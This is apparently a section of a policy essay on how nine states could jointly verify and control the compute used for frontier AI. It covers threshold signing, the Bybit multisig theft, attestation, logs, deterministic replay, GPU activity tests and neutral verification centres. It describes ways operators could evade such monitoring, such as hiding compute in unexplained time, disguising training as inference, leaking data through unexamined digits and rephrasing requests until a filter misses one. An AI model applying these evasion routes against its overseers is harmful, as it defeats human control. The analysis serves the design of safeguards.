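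If the states choose binding rules, they should make sure the other eight could keep their own machines running without an American signature. A 6-of-9 threshold for extensions would allow this. The eight would still need the US to sign any new rules, so the states should also agree beforehand on how the chips would recognise a new set of approvers if a member seized its data centres.

The other states would still have some leverage because AI chips go out of date. According to the figures Petrie and Aarne use, a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development within about four years of the next generation's launch. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are on Forethought's list because the semiconductor industry depends on them, could refuse to supply what the US needed to make replacements. That would hurt a host that wanted to stay ahead for a decade, but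 would have little effect on one that needed the chips only for the first few months after the project created AGI.

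## Checking what the keyholders are asked to approve

Thresholds, leases and kill switches all depend on keyholders knowing what they are approving. In February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in a transaction that the required number of keyholders had approved with their own keys.

### A valid quorum for the wrong transaction

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept a large store of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a wallet whose keys stayed offline. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that moving money out took at least three signers. On 21 February the signers received a request to top up a second wallet that the exchange used for daily business, a transfer that Bybit (2025) described as routine.

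Bybit's signers approved a different transaction from the one on their screens. Attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, whose web page Bybit used to prepare and approve transactions, and had altered the page. It displayed an ordinary transfer to the right address while sending the signers' devices a transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Once enough people had signed, the attackers took more than 400,000 ether. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

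The threshold scheme worked as intended. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that outside researchers had found no flaw in the wallet's contracts, the blockchain programs that count approvals. The attackers did not need to steal any keys, because the owners used them willingly.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that he saw the correct details on the genuine Safe{Wallet} site but did not check them on the hardware device that held his key. The device had received the altered data, so a careful comparison might have exposed the fraud. But such devices often display complicated transactions as long strings of characters that few people can interpret.

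More signers would not have helped much, because they would all have relied on the same page and been deceived in the same way. ICANN's ceremony avoids this problem because Verisign's representative reads out a checksum calculated from Verisign's own copy of the file.

Bybit also had no chance to check the result before it took effect, whereas Verisign checks the root key's signatures before using them. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said investigators had recovered or frozen about $40 million, less than 3% of the loss. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) lists earlier thefts of $230 million from WazirX and $50 million from Radiant Capital that used similar methods.

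Forethought's nine states would face the same danger if they all read requests through software supplied by the company that runs the model. Each state should translate the raw request into readable form on its own computers, with software its own staff wrote. Under a 6-of-9 rule, an attacker would then have to deceive six separate systems.

### Three requests compared

Even an accurate display can show keyholders only what a request contains. When the request involves AI model weights or compute, its contents may reveal only a small part of the consequences of approving it.

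| Request | What keyholders can compare with a published checksum | What they have to infer | What their approval permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign this short file | The whole file | Whether the machine signs what it displays, which outsiders can check afterwards | Nine signatures with fixed dates |
| Run this model for a month | The weights, the software and its settings | How the model will answer requests that nobody has written yet, and whether the operator runs anything else | Any answers the model can produce in that time |
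| Carry out this training run | The starting weights, the code, the data and the settings | What the finished model will be able and inclined to do | A new model, and every later use of it |

A data centre generating 250,000 tokens a second would produce 648 billion tokens in 30 days, or about 2.6 terabytes of text. That is roughly a billion times the size of the nine signatures that ICANN's officers approve. The keyholders would also be voting before any of the text had been generated.

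If nine governments calculate the same checksum, they know that they all have the same weights, but they can't tell from it how the model behaves. A tiny change to one weight would alter the checksum but hardly affect the answers, and the checksum of a model retrained to help criminals would look like any other. Anyone who knows the weights of the two-weight model [2, 3] can predict its every answer, but nobody can do that for a model with a trillion weights.

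The keyholders therefore have to rely on tests. If testers try 10,000 prompts and see no dangerous answer, they can be 95% confident that the true rate on similar prompts is below about 3 in 10,000. A service handling a million requests a day could still give about 300 dangerous answers daily. Users will also send prompts unlike those tested, sometimes on purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists further difficulties, including knowing what to test for and getting a model to show its full abilities.

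Approving a training run is harder still. There is no finished model to test, so keyholders can check the training plan but have to predict what model it will produce.

### Software statements and activity logs

Evidence collected while the machines are running can reduce how much the keyholders have to take on trust. The simplest kind is attestation, in which a machine sends a statement identifying the software it is running. This detects an operator who swaps in different software. It does not detect an operator who gives the approved program a forbidden task, unless the program blocks it. It also misses forbidden work done on a machine that sends no statements.

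The next step is a log of what each chip did. For a training run, Scher and Thiergart propose that the operator record everything needed to repeat it, including the data, the settings, the starting point for random choices and copies of the weights saved during training. They estimated in 2024 that operators could set up such logs within a year. Inspectors would then add up the work they had verified and compare it with the total the chips could have done. If the difference were too small for a forbidden project, the operator would have shown that it had not run one on those chips.

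Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations might really take 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could exaggerate the repetition and use up to a third of the total, in this case, for something else. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, leaving even 1% of the time unexplained would be enough to run 1,000 of them in secret all month.

Inspectors could also measure a chip's power use or network traffic from outside, which would reveal less about the operator's secrets. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government could disguise training as inference if it accepted, for example, a 20% loss of speed. Inspectors would do better if they could first read the code while recording the chip's power use, and later check whether its power use departs from that pattern. They would need to see the code again after every major change.

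A more promising option is to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors would divide the accelerators into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. A group could still answer questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth. But groups training one model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full exchange at a megabyte per second would take 23 days. This limit would let the nine states approve a month of inference without permitting a large training run.

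Scher and Thiergart think existing equipment could enforce communication limits within a year. However, developers are finding ways to train with much less communication, and limits strict enough to stop that training might also block permitted work with images or video.

### Repeating a sample of the work

A log is more convincing if someone else can repeat the work and get the same result. This is hard with AI models because computers round numbers, and the rounded result can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Accelerators do many additions at once and may not finish them in the same order each time, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

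Alves and colleagues removed this variation from EigenAI by fixing the order of the additions, the software versions, the type of chip and the starting point for random choices. They then ran 10,000 tests on two separate H100 machines, using 1,000 prompts. Every result was identical to the last bit, and results still matched when the team changed the number of requests processed together or gave the chips other work at the same time. Replies took about 1.8% longer. At one point faulty memory caused mismatches, which stopped when the team switched on error correction.

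With exact repetition, a verifier can compare two checksums instead of judging whether two replies are close enough. But the verifier needs the same type of chip. When Alves and colleagues compared an A100 with an H100, none of the results matched. The nine states would therefore have to use American chips to check other American chips. The study also covered only inference, not training across thousands of accelerators. It found no false mismatches in 10,000 tests, but that many tests cannot rule out a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, so a state should repeat a failed check before accusing anyone.

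Checking only a sample makes this practical, but it catches frequent cheating much more reliably than rare cheating. If verifiers repeat one reply in a thousand, an operator who falsifies 5,000 replies has a 99% chance of getting caught, while one who falsifies a single reply has a 0.1% chance.

EigenAI discourages cheating by making operators put down a deposit, which they lose if a group of verifiers finds a mismatch. Let G be the gain from cheating, S the deposit and p the chance of detection. Cheating loses money on average if

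(1 − p) × G < p × S

If a cheater would gain $1 million by succeeding and lose a $9 million deposit if caught, a 10% chance of detection is just enough to remove the expected profit. That may deter a company running a trading program, but it would not deter a government that expected to gain control of AGI, because no deposit could match the value of that control.

The scheme also assumes that verifiers holding at least two thirds of the deposits are honest and that the enclaves they use are secure. Even then, a match shows only that the operator ran the declared model on the declared prompt. A forbidden prompt would pass if the operator ran it as declared. A training run on data chosen to make the model misbehave would also pass, unless somebody examined the data. Work the operator never logged would not be in the sample.

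### Testing whether a chip is busy

Inspectors could look for unlogged work by timing how long a chip takes to solve puzzles. A chip already running an AI model should take longer, or have less memory free. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues tried this in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), without trusting either the chip or the computer that controls it.

They tested four kinds of puzzle, including one that makes the chip guess many numbers until one passes a test. Another is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous answer, and a third multiplies very large tables of numbers with the same circuits that AI models use. Running language models on the same chip slowed the answers, and larger models generally slowed them more.

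Because the chip has to keep solving these three puzzles, they raised power consumption, took up memory and noticeably slowed legitimate work. The time needed to solve the search puzzle also varies by chance. It roughly follows an exponential distribution, so even an idle chip would take more than twice its average time on about 14% of puzzles. An inspector would therefore need many answers before drawing a conclusion.

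The fourth puzzle tests memory. The inspector fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that uses it. If the operator has moved the data out to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower link. In 550 tests on an H100, this added more than 350 milliseconds, which made it easy to tell whether the data had been moved. The test detected a model with 72 billion weights because the model left too little room for the data. The test used almost no extra power and hardly slowed the chip, but it occupied three quarters of an 80-gigabyte card's memory.

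That makes it a poor way to supervise a chip that is supposed to be running a large model. It would be more useful after a stop order, when the other states want to know whether the host's machines are idle. If the whole site were meant to be off, they could measure its electricity supply instead, so the test would matter most at a site where some machines were still allowed to run.

A host could still use the remaining 20 gigabytes for a smaller model, perhaps one with more than ten billion weights. The test also covers only the chips that inspectors know about. Monfared and colleagues did not set an alarm threshold or measure how often the method would flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one. They describe the results as signals of activity, not as proof that a chip ran a particular program.

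### A data centre that both sides have checked

Verifying a log by repeating the work raises a problem of trust. The operator has to show the verifier its model, code and data, which may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by researchers at Oxford, propose to do the checking in a second data centre that both sides have inspected and neither controls:

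1. Both sides examine the hardware in the operator's data centre and in another on neutral territory, then monitor both sites for tampering.

2. While the operator's machines work, they send the other side commitments, like those in FROST, to the code, inputs and outputs.

3. The operator later sends the encrypted data to the neutral site. Machines there confirm that the data match the commitments, so the operator cannot substitute a cleaner record.

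4. The machines run the other side's secret tests on the data, release only the results and delete the rest.

The commitments could come from enclaves, which are already available, although an owner with physical access can defeat them. They could also come from recorders attached to the network between machines. Recorders are much simpler than accelerators, so rival states could build them together in older chip factories or inspect each other's. Harack and colleagues think such equipment might take as little as several months of focused work, but say the cost and difficulty of using it at scale are unknown. They also raise the possibility of using several recorders from different countries, with an alarm if their commitments differ. This would suit the nine states well because it would make them less dependent on American chips and avoid giving everyone the same faulty display.

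None of this exists yet as a complete system. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules for data-centre computation today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They give no error rates. A dishonest operator whose records matched the commitments would still pass if the tests did not check for the violation.

An operator could also smuggle information out in digits that nobody examines, such as the last decimal places of a result. Exactly repeatable inference would make this harder, because a single altered digit would cause a mismatch. Models that use the internet are more difficult to verify, because a verifier who repeats last month's web search cannot expect the same answer, and each search may carry information out of the building. Harack and colleagues consider this problem potentially unsolvable. EigenAI does not yet cover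 it, though its developers plan to add signed records of outside calls.

People could help where automatic tests fall short. A human assessor can notice that a short plan for using a model makes no sense, but could add little by looking at a terabyte of weights. Because no one can wipe an assessor's memory afterwards, Harack and colleagues suggest letting assessors report only a yes or no on each question, perhaps with a flag visible from outside the building. In extreme cases assessors might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

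### Approving tasks or approving a policy

The nine states have to decide what to vote on. Scher and Thiergart describe two options for chips that can enforce permissions. A regulator could approve every job, or it could issue a licence for a set period or amount of computing and renew it if the records met agreed conditions.

Having people approve every job keeps the decision with them, but there are far too many jobs to review. If a service received a million requests a day and each took ten minutes to review, every state would need about 21,000 full-time reviewers. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who read 48 a day would see about one per working year. People who approve thousands of harmless requests tend to stop reading them, and Bybit's signers thought the transfer they were signing was routine.

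A quorum makes this inattention worse. Under a 6-of-9 rule, a request fails only if at least four states refuse. If each state independently has a 50% chance of noticing a problem, at least four will notice about 75% of the time. If fatigue lowers each state's chance to 10%, at least four will notice less than 1% of the time. If any one state could hold a request for a day, much like the short pause suggested for the machines, the chance of at least one warning would be 61% even with that fatigue.

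With a policy, officials read one document carefully and machines apply it to every request. For example, they might allow one set of weights, identified by its checksum, to run on 2,000 listed accelerators until 31 March without internet access. Machines can check those conditions without interpreting anything the model writes. To enforce a ban on helping to design weapons, however, a program has to judge what each request means. If that program missed 1% of dangerous requests, and its errors were independent, a user who tried 100 phrasings of the same dangerous request would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

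Keyholders who approve a policy are therefore trusting the people who write it, the programmers who turn it into code and the hardware that enforces it. A loophole in a policy stays open for every request until someone finds it, whereas wrongly approving one task is a single mistake. Signed updates to the chips' rules would carry the same risk. Before voting, each state could run last month's logged requests through the proposed policy on its own computers and check every decision that would change. This would expose many drafting errors, but not a loophole that nobody had yet tried to use. Harack and colleagues also recommend developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

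The states would do best to use a policy for everyday requests and vote separately on the most important decisions, such as training runs, new weights and changes to the policy itself. There might be a few dozen of these a year, so officials could study each one. The policy should also prevent anyone from disguising one of these decisions as an everyday request. Bybit's signers thought they were moving money when they were giving away control of the wallet. If the wallet had delayed every change of control by a day, the exchange's staff would have had time to notice that the money had not arrived.

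A compulsory wait would delay fixes for security flaws, and an exception for emergencies would encourage attackers to make their requests look urgent. The states could instead let a few members tighten the policy immediately, but keep the wait for any change that would let the machines do more.
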